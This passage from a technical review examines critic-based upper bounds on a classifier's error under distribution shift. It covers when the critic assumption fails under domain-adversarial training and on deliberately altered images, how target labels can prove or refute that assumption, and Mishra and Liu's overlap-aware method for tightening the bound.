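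The classifier was right on about 75% of source comments and 65% of target comments. The bound implied an accuracy of at least 58% on the target comments, so it held by 7 points. If the calculation used all the validation comments, the sampling margin was about 3.6 points, and the bound would have held without it. This success is more convincing than many of the image results because the samples were large, so the sampling margin could do little to compensate for a weak critic. However, it covers only one shift and one classifier, and the assumption of a shared labelling is doubtful for toxic language.

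There is even less clinical evidence. Marchant and colleagues' experiment with heart disease records tested whether a critic could detect a shift, not whether an error bound held, and the 2023 averages probably don't include the hospital shifts.

These tests also don't show what would happen with much larger pretrained models. Richer features could bring the true labelling closer to a linear function, which would make the critic assumption safer. They could also make it easier for a critic to separate source from target, which would push the bound towards 100%. For language models that write free text, the definition of disagreement is unsettled, since two differently worded answers may mean the same thing. Mishra and Liu leave the extension to such models for future work.

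## Where has the assumption failed?

The critic assumption has failed most often for networks trained with the domain-adversarial methods DANN and CDAN, as Rosenfeld and Garg predicted. Later experiments also produced false bounds for networks trained in the ordinary way.

A bound can be false because the critic class is too small, because training missed a damaging critic in the class, or because the samples were unlucky. If the critic assumption holds, unlucky samples have a probability of at most δ, so they can't explain frequent failures. Poor training is at least partly the cause if another critic from the same class gives a true bound on the same data. A class that is too small is the hardest cause to establish, because nobody can compute the best critic in the class.

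### Why domain-adversarial training lowers the bound

Domain-adversarial training uses a second model, the *discriminator*, to predict from an input's features whether the input came from the source or the target. The network learns to classify source inputs correctly and to produce features from which the discriminator can't tell source from target. The hope is that if source and target features look alike, a classifier that works on the source features will also work on the target features.

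Any critic can act as a discriminator. Let it guess "source" when the critic agrees with ĥ and "target" when the critic disagrees. If half the inputs come from each distribution, its accuracy is

½ [1 − ε_S(ĥ, h′)] + ½ ε_T(ĥ, h′) = (1 + Δ(ĥ, h′)) / 2.

The critic in the earlier worked example disagreed with ĥ on 3% of source inputs and 21% of target inputs. Used as a discriminator, it would correctly classify 97% of source inputs and 21% of target inputs, an average of 59%.

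Rosenfeld and Garg apply this identity in reverse. If the source and target features are so alike that no discriminator exceeds 55% accuracy, no critic can have a discrepancy above 2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.10. For a classifier with 8% source error, the bound is then at most 18% plus the sampling margin, whether the true target error is 10% or 60%. Mishra and Liu trained discriminators of several sizes on a few of the benchmark datasets, and their average accuracy was between 66% and 71%. A critic that separated source from target with 71% accuracy would have a discrepancy of 0.42.

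The limit of 10 points applies only if 55% is the best accuracy that any suitable discriminator can reach. If the discriminator used in training is weak or badly trained, a critic could still do better.

The true labelling also defines a discriminator, which guesses "target" wherever ĥ is wrong. With a source error of 8% and a target error of 60%, its accuracy would be 76%. Discriminators that use only the features can still be limited to 55%, but only if the features don't determine where ĥ is wrong. If the true label were a function of the features, the limit would also apply to the true labelling, and the low bound would be correct. Similar features therefore make the bound false only when they have lost information that the correct labels depend on.

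### An example with four inputs

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) constructs an example in which this loss is complete. The example can be reproduced with four numbers.

| Input | Distribution | Correct label | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | source | 0 | 0.25 |
| −0.25 | source | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1.25 | target | 1 | 0.25 |
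| 1.75 | target | 0 | 0.75 |

A single rule labels every source and target input correctly by assigning 1 to inputs between −0.5 and 1.5 and 0 to all others. The network computes its feature by adding 1 to negative inputs and subtracting 1 from positive ones. The source and target features then have the same distribution, so no discriminator can tell them apart better than by guessing.

A classifier that answers 1 when the feature is above 0.5 gets both source inputs right and both target inputs wrong. Any critic that uses this feature must give the same output for −0.75 and 1.25, and the same output for −0.25 and 1.75. It therefore disagrees with the classifier equally often on source and target, so its discrepancy is zero. The bound is 0% plus the sampling margin, while the true target error is 100%. Better training or more data would not help, because no function of the feature has a larger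 discrepancy.

Suppose instead that the classifier uses the original number and answers 1 for every input above −0.5. It gets both source inputs and one of the two target inputs right, so its target error is 50%. The most damaging linear critic always answers 0, so it disagrees with the classifier on half the source inputs and all of the target inputs. The bound is 50%, the same as the true error. Aligning the features therefore raised the true error from 50% to 100% and lowered the bound from 50% to 0%.

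Zhao and colleagues also prove that alignment makes some error unavoidable when class proportions differ between source and target. If the features are perfectly aligned, a classifier gives each answer equally often on both. Suppose half the source patches but 80% of the target patches contained tumour. The classifier could not predict tumour at the correct rate on both, and its source and target errors would add up to at least 30 percentage points. A classifier with almost no source error would have a target error of about 30% or more, even though every critic's discrepancy would be zero.

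Alignment can also help. *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2020) describes inputs with two features, each of which classifies the source perfectly. In one example, the first feature is always zero on the target, so domain-adversarial training has to reject it and use the second, which classifies the target perfectly. In another example, both features are perfectly aligned but only the second works on the target, and nobody can tell which one works without target labels.

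Removing information that distinguishes source from target can do harm if that information is also needed to predict the labels. Stain colour may be dispensable, but Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) point out in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* that variables whose distribution changes are often critical for prediction, and that removing them can add an error that nobody can observe. For example, if the fifth hospital saw many more cases of a rare tumour type, features that identified this type would help a discriminator tell source from target, so domain-adversarial training would discourage them.

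### Results for DANN and CDAN

The table gives the results for domain-adversarial networks in the original test and in Mishra and Liu's rerun. The shortfall is the average amount by which the true error exceeded the bound when the bound was false.

| Critics | Coverage, 2023 | Shortfall, 2023 | Coverage, 2025 | Shortfall, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 100% | none | 100% | none |
| Logits | 75.0% | 4.8 points | 75.0% | 5.0 points |
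| Logits, no sampling margin | 43.3% | 8.9 points | 28.3% | 9.6 points |

The percentages are consistent with 60 cases (30 shifts with two training methods each), so 15 of the bounds from logit critics were false in both years. If the critic assumption had always held, the expected number of false bounds at δ = 1% would have been less than one, so sampling error can't be the main cause. The bound still did better than the four softmax-based estimators, which covered between 2% and 17% of these cases and fell short by 9 to 11 points when they were too low.

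Marchant and colleagues counted 13 violations with the disagreement logistic loss and 6 with the D-BAT loss. If their 130 combinations divide evenly among the five training methods, those are rates of about 25% and 12%.

At most 6 of the 13 original failures remained under the D-BAT loss, so in at least 7 cases the same critic class contained a critic that gave a true bound. Poor training was at least partly responsible for those 7 failures. Any remaining failures could have occurred because the class was too small or because training failed to find its best critic with either loss.

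The bounds from feature critics held in all 60 cases. This is surprising because domain-adversarial training is meant to make source and target features alike, which would be expected to make feature critics fail too. Evidently, DANN and CDAN left the features far from identical. On average, the bound from feature critics was 19 points above the true error, compared with 28 points for the other networks.

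For logit critics, the published averages imply that the bound without its margin was about 4 points below the true error on networks trained with domain-adversarial methods (DANN and CDAN), and about 5 points above it on the other networks. Domain-adversarial training was associated with a drop of about 9 points in the bound relative to the true error, for both logit and feature critics. With feature critics, the bound was high enough to stay above the true error on average despite the drop. Feature critics are therefore the safer choice for DANN and CDAN networks, although a training method that aligned the features more closely could push their bound below the true error too.

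Mishra and Liu's version of the bound, which discourages the critic from disagreeing where source and target overlap, was less reliable than the original. For domain-adversarial networks, it held in 73.3% of cases with logit critics and 93.3% with feature critics, so four bounds were false where the original method had none. They explain that when features have lost information about the target, the two distributions seem to overlap more, which lowers the bound even when the true error is high.

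### False bounds after ordinary training

In 2023, Rosenfeld and Garg wrote that the few violations they saw occurred only with domain-adversarial representations, a type of learned representation, although their table also contains a violation of a tenth of a point for another network. Marchant and colleagues found violations without domain-adversarial training. They trained their own networks in the ordinary way, and for some choices of loss, some bounds were false even on unaltered targets.

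The clearest case is Entity13, where only the disagreement logistic loss gave a valid bound. The D-BAT loss gave a bound that was 2.3 points too low, and Ginsberg's loss gave one that was 11.8 points too low.

A critic's bound is the sum of its discrepancy, the source error and the sampling margin, so subtracting the discrepancy from the bound gives the other two terms combined. The true error minus those two terms is the smallest discrepancy that would have made the bound true. The table compares this minimum with the discrepancy achieved with each loss, in percentage points, for the five unaltered targets with at least one clear violation.

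| Target | Discrepancy required | Ginsberg | D-BAT | Disagreement logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity13 | 21.1 | 9.3 | 18.7 | 23.0 |
| Entity30 | 26.4 | 14.6 | 33.4 | 33.1 |
| Living17 | 23.6 | 15.9 | 31.2 | 39.0 |
| Nonliving26 | 29.9 | 26.2 | 51.0 | 46.1 |
| CIFAR-10, pixelated | 21.0 | 17.1 | 65.9 | 36.9 |

Ginsberg's loss was insufficient on all five, while the disagreement logistic loss was sufficient on all five with the same networks and critic class. So the bounds from Ginsberg's loss were false because the critics were poorly trained. On the pixelated images, for instance, the class contained a critic almost four times as damaging as the one trained with Ginsberg's loss.

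For the D-BAT loss on Entity13, the causes are harder to separate. The required discrepancy is the true labelling's discrepancy minus the margin, and the disagreement logistic critic exceeded it by only 1.9 points. If the margin was larger than that, even this critic had a smaller discrepancy than the true labelling on the samples used, and its bound held only because of the margin. A margin below 1.9 points would require about 32,000 samples on each side, which seems unlikely for this benchmark.

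If there were 5,000 samples on each side, the margin would be 4.8 points at δ = 1%, and the true labelling would have a discrepancy of 25.9 points, about 7 more than the D-BAT critic's. Poor training would account for at least 4 of those points, because the disagreement logistic loss found a critic in the same class with a discrepancy that much higher. The other 3 points could come from a class that is too small, from incomplete training with both losses, or partly from chance. Sampling noise would be about 1 point, far too little to explain the full 7. The split between these causes might also differ with newly trained critics.

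Four of the five targets in the table are BREEDS shifts, in which the network is tested on unfamiliar kinds of object. If it gives an unfamiliar animal nearly the same scores as a familiar one from the wrong class, logit critics can't separate the two, so discrepancies stay low while the true error is high. This is a plausible explanation for the pattern, but nobody seems to have tested it.

### Images altered to mislead the bound

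Marchant and colleagues also tried to push the true error above the bound by altering up to half of the target images, changing each colour value by at most 1.6% of its range. The next table shows some results before and after they altered half the images. CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected set of photographs that imitates the CIFAR-10 test set.

| Target | True error | Bound, Ginsberg | Bound, disagreement logistic | Bound, D-BAT |
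|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 9.3% → 35.7% | 14.9% → 15.4% | 19.4% → 20.2% | 28.7% → 28.5% |
| CIFAR-10 with frost | 16.9% → 35.7% | 16.9% → 14.5% | 26.5% → 27.0% | 56.7% → 51.9% |
| Entity13 | 46.5% → 69.7% | 34.7% → 29.3% | 48.4% → 44.9% | 44.2% → 47.0% |
| Living17 | 69.5% → 83.7% | 61.8% → 49.8% | 84.9% → 75.0% | 77.1% → 80.1% |
| Satellite images, 2016–18 | 47.1% → 71.7% | 55.3% → 46.1% | 74.5% → 69.7% | 95.3% → 92.5% |

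On CIFAR-10.1, the true error rose by 26 points while each of the three bounds moved by less than 1 point, so all three went from true to false. Across the 17 targets, altering half the images led to at least 12 false bounds with Ginsberg's loss, 9 with the disagreement logistic loss and 4 with the D-BAT loss. The D-BAT loss did best even though these alterations were designed against critics trained with it.

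Sampling error can't explain failures of this size on so many targets. On CIFAR-10.1, even the highest bound was 7 points too low after adding the margin. It is less clear whether the critic class lacked a sufficient critic or training failed to find one. The altered images may have received ordinary-looking scores for the wrong label, which would give logit critics little basis for disagreeing. But training with any of the three losses can miss the best critic, so the failure of all three doesn't prove that the class lacked a sufficient one. For frost and the satellite images, the D-BAT bounds held, so the class contained a sufficient critic and training with the other two losses failed to find one.

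These results come from a stress test, so they are weak evidence of how often the bound fails when a hospital buys a new scanner. They matter more where people have a reason to deceive the classifier, as in spam filtering or fraud detection. The main argument for the critic assumption is that nobody chose the true labelling to make ĥ fail. But someone who chooses the inputs can get the same effect by concentrating the target on inputs where ĥ is wrong and the critic agrees with it. The argument therefore gives no reason to trust the bound in such settings.

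### Bounds that reached 100%

The D-BAT loss gave fewer false bounds than the other two losses on altered images, but many of its bounds were vacuous. It gave a bound of 100% on seven unaltered targets, the ones from CIFAR-100, OfficeHome and iWildCam, where the true errors ranged from 25% to 62%.

On CIFAR-100 images with changed contrast, the critic's discrepancy was 96.9 points. By the identity above, this critic could distinguish source images from target images with 98.5% accuracy, using only the deployed network's logits. Adding the source error and the margin gave a bound of 125%, which Marchant and colleagues capped at 100%. The true error was 33%, so the true labelling's discrepancy was at most 33 points. The critic's discrepancy exceeded that by at least 60 points, so the critic assumption held, but a bound of 100% was useless.

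The identity explains both kinds of disappointing result. If the logits barely differ between source and target, every critic's discrepancy is small, so the bound may be false. A critic can reach a discrepancy near 100 points if the logits differ almost completely, and the bound is then vacuous even if the classifier is accurate.

Vacuous bounds also make the D-BAT loss look better than it is in the test with altered images. At least six of its 17 bounds were still 100% after half the images had changed, and a bound of 100% can't be false. But its advantage doesn't come only from these cases. On CIFAR-10 with frost, its bound of 51.9% was informative and true, while the other two losses gave bounds below the true error of 35.7%.

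## Can anyone tell whether the assumption holds?

With target labels, one can sometimes prove the critic assumption for a particular shift, and a large enough labelled sample can also refute it. Without target labels, no check can be certain, but Rosenfeld and Garg propose a score, based on how smoothly the critic trains, that tends to be lower when the bound is too low.

### A test that uses target labels

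If someone later labels a random sample of the target and the observed error is below the bound, the assumption could still be false, because the sampling margin may have made up for a weak critic. Rosenfeld and Garg get a stricter test by working backward through the proof of the bound.

If the trained form of the assumption is false, the true labelling has a larger discrepancy with ĥ than the critic has, so

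ε_T(ĥ) > ε_S(ĥ) + Δ(ĥ, h′).

The observed target error could then fall well below the measured right-hand side only by chance, and Hoeffding's inequality limits that chance. As before, each source example can contribute anything from −1/n_S to +1/n_S. Each target example now has a range twice as wide as before, from −1/n_T to +1/n_T, because it serves to compare ĥ both with the correct label and with the critic. The squared widths add up to 4/n_S + 4/n_T, which gives a margin of

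√[ 2(n_S + n_T) ln(1/δ) / (n_S n_T) ].

If the observed target error is at least this far below the measured source error plus the measured discrepancy, the test proves the trained form of the assumption, and therefore also the weaker ideal form. The proof is statistical, and Rosenfeld and Garg conclude in their preprint that either the assumption holds or an event with probability at most δ has occurred.

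The test was run on networks trained without domain-adversarial methods, with δ set to one in a million. Shifts with fewer than 500 target samples were left out because their margin is too large for the test to be useful. For example, the margin would be 64 points with 5,000 source examples and 68 target examples. The test proved the assumption in 55.7% of the remaining cases with feature critics and 25.7% with logit critics, which would match 39 and 18 cases out of 70.

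Rosenfeld and Garg say in their introduction that they prove the assumption for more than half the datasets, but this is true only for feature critics on the larger samples. Their main results use logit critics, for which the test succeeded in about a quarter of the larger samples and a fifth of all 90 cases.

Choosing the critic with the largest held-out discrepancy is safe for the bound, but it makes a false proof more likely, because a critic's held-out discrepancy can be high by chance. Replacing δ with δ/30 would correct for choosing among 30 critics. Rosenfeld and Garg don't mention this correction, but their δ is so small that it hardly matters. Even without it, the chance of any false proof across 70 cases with 30 critics each would be at most 0.2%.

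A more serious limitation is that a critic can pass the test only where the bound is loose. To pass, the observed error must fall below the measured sum by at least the test's margin, and the bound is above that sum by its own margin. The bound must therefore be at least 10.8 points above the observed error with 10,000 source and 10,000 target examples, and at least 33 points above it with 5,000 source and 500 target examples. Feature critics pass more often because their discrepancies are larger. A critic whose discrepancy exactly equaled that of the true labels would give the tightest valid bound but would almost never pass.

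### Can labels refute the assumption?

A case can fail the test because the assumption is false, or because the assumption is true but the critic is more damaging than the true labelling by less than the margin. Rosenfeld and Garg write that, in general, the only rigorous way to refute the assumption is to show that the bound fails on significantly more than a share δ of many shifts. Since they never saw this, they say they can't conclude that the assumption is ever false.

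This is too strong, because the test can also refute the assumption. If the assumption holds, the probability is at most δ that the observed target error exceeds the sum of the measured source error and the measured discrepancy by the test's margin. A single large labelled sample can therefore refute the trained form. Rosenfeld and Garg seem to accept this at the end of the same appendix, where they say that enough samples can settle the question for any shift. The one exception is when the critic has exactly the same discrepancy as the true labelling. The assumption is then true, but no sample size would reliably prove it.

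The earlier worked example had a source error of 8%, a discrepancy of 18 points and 10,000 samples on each side. Suppose all 10,000 target inputs now have labels. The measured source error and discrepancy sum to 26%, and the test's margin is 4.3 points at δ = 1% and 7.4 points at δ = one in a million.

| Observed target error | Result at δ = 1% | Result at δ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Below 18.6% | proved | proved |
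| 18.6% to 21.7% | proved | undecided |
| 21.7% to 30.3% | undecided | undecided |
| 30.3% to 33.4% | refuted | undecided |
| Above 33.4% | refuted | refuted |

The bound was 29.4%, which is in the undecided range. An observed error of 30% would exceed the bound without refuting the assumption at either level. With 20,000 samples on each side, the same figures would refute the assumption at δ = 1%, because the upper threshold would fall to 29.0%.

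A refutation applies only to critics someone has trained. For example, Marchant and colleagues used Ginsberg's loss on Entity13 and got a bound that was 11.8 points too low. If they had at least 1,200 samples on each side, that shortfall would refute the trained form of the assumption for this critic, even at the one-in-a-million level. It would not refute the ideal form, because training with another loss produced a more damaging critic in the same class.

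Counting violations over many shifts is a weaker test. At δ = 1%, an excess becomes significant only at four violations in 90 independent cases, so the assumption could be false for several networks without anyone noticing. The count also doesn't show which violations are due to bad luck. For domain-adversarial networks, however, 15 of 60 bounds from logit critics were false. These cases share datasets, but if the assumption always held, the probability of 15 or more violations would be at most 4%, no matter how the cases depend on each other. By Rosenfeld and Garg's own criterion, their results refute the assumption for at least some of these networks.

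### A score that needs no labels

The example with odd and even numbers shows that no check can be reliable without target labels. If the critics can change their answer at only one threshold, the assumption holds under one of the two labellings and fails under the other. The critics train on the same data in both cases, so any score based on their training is the same. Such a score can be useful only if real shifts tend to follow some pattern that this example does not follow.

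Rosenfeld and Garg noticed a possible pattern in an experiment where they trained critics on fewer and fewer feature directions and many of the bounds eventually became false. They started with all the directions, called principal components, then used the top 1/4, 1/16, 1/32, 1/64 and 1/128. For a network with 512 features, that means 512, 128, 32, 16, 8 and 4 directions. On one shift that they plot in detail, the bound failed only when the critic was trained on the top 1/128.

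With all the features, a critic's agreement with the classifier on source data peaked early in training, then slowly declined as the critic overfitted and learned to disagree on the target. With fewer directions, agreement rose more slowly and less steadily. One likely reason is that a critic with very few directions can't easily separate source from target, so learning to disagree on the target also lowers its agreement on the source. With only four directions, it may not even be able to reproduce the classifier's answers on the source.

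Their score measures how unsteady the rise is. Let a_i be the share of source inputs on which the critic agrees with the classifier after epoch i, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. Let m be the epoch with the highest agreement. Then

score = a_m / (a_1 + |a_2 − a_1| + … + |a_m − a_(m−1)|).

Here are two made-up training runs:

| Agreement after each epoch | Highest agreement | Total movement up to that point | Score |
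|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.90, 0.96, 0.95, 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.70 + 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.50, 0.70, 0.60, 0.80, 0.75, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 1.20 | 0.75 |

The decline at the end of the first run doesn't count, because it comes after the maximum. In the second run, agreement fell twice before its maximum, by 0.10 and 0.05. Agreement has to recover from each fall to reach the maximum, so each fall adds twice its size to the total. The score is therefore a_m / (a_m + 2D), where D is the sum of the falls before the maximum.

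Under this formula, the score doesn't depend on how fast the critic learns. A critic whose agreement takes 50 epochs to climb from 0.50 to 0.90 still scores 1 if its agreement never falls, even though slow learning was part of the warning sign. Rosenfeld and Garg say this was simply the first measure they tried and they expect it could be greatly improved.

Over all the numbers of directions, the score was roughly linearly related to the gap between the bound and the true error. They then kept only the bounds whose score exceeded some threshold:

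| Bounds kept | Mean error of the prediction | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Logit critics, no use of the score | 0.15 | 99% |
| Score above 0.95 | 0.14 | 96% |
| Score above 0.9 | 0.13 | 88% |
| Score above 0.8 | 0.10 | 73% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.8 cuts the mean error by 4 points, but the share of false bounds rises from 4% to 27%. Using logit critics without the sampling margin does slightly better on both measures, with a mean error of about 0.09 and coverage of 75.6%.

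The correlation is also weaker evidence than it seems. Removing directions lowers both the score and the bound, so the two would be correlated even if the score reflected only the number of directions. A more convincing test would use a fixed critic class and check whether low scores identify the false bounds, but Rosenfeld and Garg don't report one. The figures in the first row match those for networks trained without domain-adversarial methods, so there is no evidence that the score would have flagged the false bounds for DANN and CDAN.

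The score can also be high when training has failed. If the critic keeps making the same predictions as the classifier, its agreement is 1 after every epoch and its score is 1, but its discrepancy is zero. Mishra and Liu start each critic as a copy of the classifier. If a critic's agreement is highest after the first epoch, its score is also 1, regardless of later epochs. Neither of the 2025 reruns appears to have tested the score, and there seems to be no other published test of it.

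### Monitoring with late or missing labels

Suppose pathologists at the fifth hospital label 500 randomly chosen patches a few months after the classifier goes into use. Those labels measure its error directly, so checking the critic's bound against them is useful mainly for judging whether to trust the bound in periods without labels.

With 10,000 source examples and δ = 1%, the test's margin would be 13.9 points, so most results would probably be undecided. The hospital can reduce the margin by measuring the critic's disagreement with the classifier on 10,000 other target patches, which don't need labels, and using the 500 labelled ones only to measure the error. The same use of Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of 7.6 points.

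The labelled patches have to be a random sample. If pathologists check only the patches that the classifier marks as tumour, they will miss the tumours it overlooks, and a low observed error could seem to prove the assumption when it is false. Repeated testing also needs a smaller δ for each test, since twelve monthly tests at δ = 1% have up to a 12% chance of wrongly confirming the assumption at least once.

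A proof applies to one classifier, one critic and one target distribution, so it may no longer apply once the hospital buys a new scanner or retrains its network. Several proofs on similar shifts would be a reason for confidence, but they would provide little evidence about a different kind of shift.

If labels never arrive, the hospital can run the test only on earlier, labeled shifts. For the current shift, it can only calculate the score. A low score is a reason to train more critics or give them more features, although it may only mean that the learning rate was too high. A high score isn't reassuring, because a critic that has learned nothing can have a perfect score.

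## Can the bound be tightened without losing its validity?

For networks trained without domain-adversarial methods, the bound from logit critics is about 15 points above the true error on average. Mishra and Liu try to narrow this gap by no longer rewarding the critic for disagreeing with ĥ on inputs that are common in both source and target. Training otherwise pushes the critic to agree with ĥ on these inputs because they occur in the source and to disagree because they occur in the target. Mishra and Liu argue that this conflict makes training unstable and produces critics that disagree with ĥ more than necessary.

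The conflict doesn't raise the bound by itself. As in the three-region example, disagreement raises the discrepancy only where the target density is higher than the source density. To lower the bound, the new method has to give up some of that disagreement, which is safe only if the critic's discrepancy is still at least as large as the true labelling's.

### A separate assumption for the overlap

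The overlap O is the set of inputs where the source and target densities both exceed some number α. Mishra and Liu illustrate it with α = 0.02 and two bell curves centred at −3 and 3. If both curves have a standard deviation of 2, the overlap runs from about −1.3 to 1.3 and contains 18% of each distribution.

Every disagreement between two classifiers happens either inside or outside O, so the discrepancy splits into two parts:

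Δ(h, h′) = Δ_in(h, h′) + Δ_out(h, h′).

Δ_in is the probability that a random target input lies in O and the classifiers disagree on it, minus the same probability for a random source input. Δ_out is the corresponding difference outside O. Mishra and Liu replace the critic assumption with two others:

- The overlap assumption is Δ_in(ĥ, y\*) ≤ 0. Inside the overlap, ĥ's mistakes make up no larger a share of the target than of the source.
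- The outside assumption is Δ_out(ĥ, y\*) ≤ Δ_out(ĥ, h′), where h′ is a critic trained to make Δ_out large. It is the old critic assumption, limited to inputs outside the overlap.

They justify the overlap assumption by noting that ĥ was trained on many source examples in this region and should be accurate there. They see no reason for it to do worse on the target.

The bound follows from the identity for the true labelling:

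ε_T(ĥ) = ε_S(ĥ) + Δ_in(ĥ, y\*) + Δ_out(ĥ, y\*) ≤ ε_S(ĥ) + Δ_out(ĥ, h′).

The overlap assumption removes the middle term, and the outside assumption replaces the last one. The sampling margin stays the same, provided nobody used the held-out samples to choose O.

The proof in Mishra and Liu's appendix contains a gap. It starts with the critic's whole discrepancy and then drops Δ_in(ĥ, h′), citing the overlap assumption. But that assumption is about the true labelling and implies nothing about the critic. The derivation above doesn't need this step, so the theorem is correct as stated.

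The strength of the overlap assumption depends on α. If α is so high that O is empty, the new bound is the same as the original. If α is zero and both densities are positive everywhere, O contains every input, and the overlap assumption is then that the target error is no higher than the source error, which is what the user wanted to find out. Mishra and Liu say that the ideal choice would be the smallest α for which the assumption holds on held-out data, but checking this requires target labels. O also depends on the scale of the inputs. Doubling all ten logits of a CIFAR-10 network divides their density by 1,024, so the same α would define a different region.

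### When does the overlap assumption fail?

Suppose the overlap consists of faintly stained patches, which make up 20% of patches at the training hospitals and 50% at the fifth hospital. The classifier is wrong on 10% of faint patches at every hospital. It is wrong on 5% of the other patches at the training hospitals and 30% at the fifth.

| Patches | Share of source | Mistakes, as a share of all source patches | Share of target | Mistakes, as a share of all target patches |
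|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 20% | 2% | 50% | 5% |
| Outside | 80% | 4% | 50% | 15% |
| Total | 100% | 6% | 100% | 20% |

The overlap assumption fails because 0.05 is more than 0.02, even though the classifier is no worse on faint patches at the fifth hospital than elsewhere. Suppose the critic's discrepancy outside the overlap is 12 points. This satisfies the outside assumption, since the true labelling's discrepancy there is 11 points. The bound is then 6 + 12 = 18% plus the sampling margin, while the true error is 20%. With 10,000 samples on each side, the margin of 3.4 points would raise the bound to 21.4%, so it would still hold despite the failed assumption. With a million samples on each side, the margin would be too small to cover the 2-point gap, and the bound would fall below the true error.

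If the shares were reversed, with the overlap making up 50% of the source and 20% of the target, the assumption would hold even if the classifier's error rate on faint patches were 2.5 times as high at the fifth hospital. The assumption therefore depends as much on how common these inputs are as on how accurately the classifier labels them.

Mishra and Liu's argument better supports a different assumption, that the classifier's error *rate* inside the overlap is no higher on the target than on the source. Then Δ_in(ĥ, y\*) is at most the source error rate inside O times the difference between the target's and the source's shares of O. In the example, this is 10% × (50% − 20%) = 3 points, and adding them gives a true bound of 21%. Mishra and Liu's bound doesn't include this term. Estimating it takes only source labels and unlabelled target inputs, though it would need its own allowance for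 sampling. This assumption could also fail, because the target may contain more of the difficult inputs within the overlap.

There is little direct evidence for the overlap assumption. Mishra and Liu write that on synthetic data the classifier's mistakes inside the overlap were about equally common on both sides. But their supporting curves show discrepancies between the classifier and its critics, not between the classifier and the true labelling. They also had target labels for all the real benchmarks, so they could have measured Δ_in(ĥ, y\*) there, but they don't report doing so.

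### Training with a domain classifier

Estimating densities is hard when inputs have many dimensions, so the algorithm uses a small *domain classifier* instead of calculating O. The classifier tells source inputs from target inputs, like the discriminator in domain-adversarial training.

1. Train the domain classifier on equal numbers of source and target inputs, using the same features or logits as the critic. Let s(x) be the probability it gives that x came from the target.
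2. Start the critic as a copy of the deployed classifier.
3. Train the critic to minimise cross-entropy on the source plus the disagreement logistic loss on the target, with each target input's loss multiplied by s(x).
4. Choose among 30 such critics as in the original method.

A target input that looks nothing like the source data has a weight near 1, so the critic gains about as much by disagreeing there as in the original method. An input that looks equally like source and target data has a weight of one half.

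These weights don't match the definition of the overlap. A perfect domain classifier would give x the weight p_T(x) / (p_S(x) + p_T(x)), which depends only on the ratio of the densities, whereas membership of O depends on whether each density exceeds α. If the target density is nine times the source density, the weight is 0.9 even when x is well inside O. The bound can still hold, since the theorem allows any critic that satisfies the outside assumption, but training optimizes a slightly different quantity from the one in the theorem.

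The quality of the domain classifier also matters. If it overfits, it gives nearly every target training input a weight near 1, which reproduces the original method. If it learns nothing, it gives every input a weight of one half, which weakens the critic even when source and target are easy to tell apart. Mishra and Liu tried networks with one to four layers on some of the datasets. The average distance between bound and true error stayed between 12.2 and 12.8 points, although the probabilities were off by 9 to 19 points on average. They don't report how coverage varied. Weighting the source inputs as well made no significant difference.

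To see what the weights do, they generated 4,000 two-dimensional datasets with two classes, curved class boundaries and varying amounts of overlap. As the overlap grew, critics trained with the original method began to disagree with the classifier on the source and still disagreed with it often on the target. Critics trained with the weights kept agreeing with it on the source and agreed with it more on the target, and their bounds were closer to the true error. For both kinds of critic, Δ_out was nearly equal to the whole discrepancy, so the bound fell because training found a critic with a smaller discrepancy, not because the formula leaves out Δ_in.

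### Tighter bounds and more violations

Mishra and Liu tested the method on the features that Rosenfeld and Garg released. For networks trained without domain-adversarial methods, the results at δ = 1% were:

| Critics | Method | Average distance from true error | Coverage | Average shortfall when too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | Original | 15.3 points | 98.9% | 1.7 points |
| Logits | Overlap-aware | 11.9 points | 93.4% | 2.9 points |
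| Features | Original | 28.4 points | 100% | none |
| Features | Overlap-aware | 25.4 points | 98.9% | 3.1 points |

With logit critics, the reported percentages are consistent with 91 cases, though the paper's text mentions 94 predictions, so the exact counts are slightly uncertain. Assuming 91, the original bound held in 90 cases and the new one in 85. The new bound held in the one case where the original had failed, by 0.3 points, but failed in six where the original had held. A paired test gives strong evidence that the new bounds are lower (p ≈ 2 × 10^(−7)).

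In their abstract, Mishra and Liu describe the method as "remaining valid and reliable". This is fair in comparison with the four softmax-based estimators, which covered less than 30% of the same cases, but generous for a bound that should fail at most 1% of the time. If the cases were independent and both assumptions always held, the chance of six or more violations would be about 1 in 3,000. The cases share datasets, which weakens this evidence, but the assumptions probably failed for some of these networks. Mishra and Liu suspect that the domain classifier sometimes overestimated the overlap.

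A user who accepts more violations in return for a lower bound can more simply raise δ. Going from 1% to 15% shrinks every sampling margin by 36%. The margin averaged about 10 points in these tests, so the original bound would fall by 3 to 4 points, about as much as the new method lowers it. The overlap-aware bound is an improvement only if it holds in more cases than the original bound does at δ = 15%, and Mishra and Liu don't report this comparison.

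The bound fell most for networks that were accurate on the target and hardly at all for those with high target errors, which is a point in the method's favour. Mishra and Liu explain that source and target probably overlap little when accuracy is low, so the weights stay near 1 and the critic barely changes. Most of the mistaken reductions were in the middle of the range.

In the CivilComments test, the overlap-aware bound raised the guaranteed minimum accuracy on the target from 58% to 63%. The classifier's true accuracy there was about 65%, so the tighter bound was still valid and more informative, but it left a margin of only about two percentage points.

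With a source error of about 25% and the sampling margin of about 3.6 points estimated earlier, the original critic had a discrepancy of about 13 points and the overlap-aware critic about 8, while the true labelling had 10. The new critic's discrepancy was apparently smaller than the true labelling's, and the bound held because of the margin. The figures are rounded and sampling noise is close to a point, so this single case doesn't prove that the assumptions failed, but it is what one would expect if the method reduces the critic's disagreement too much.

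### Are critics too pessimistic or too weak?

Marchant and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that existing losses fail to find the most damaging critic. Mishra and Liu's change lowers the discrepancy, while the D-BAT loss usually raises it.

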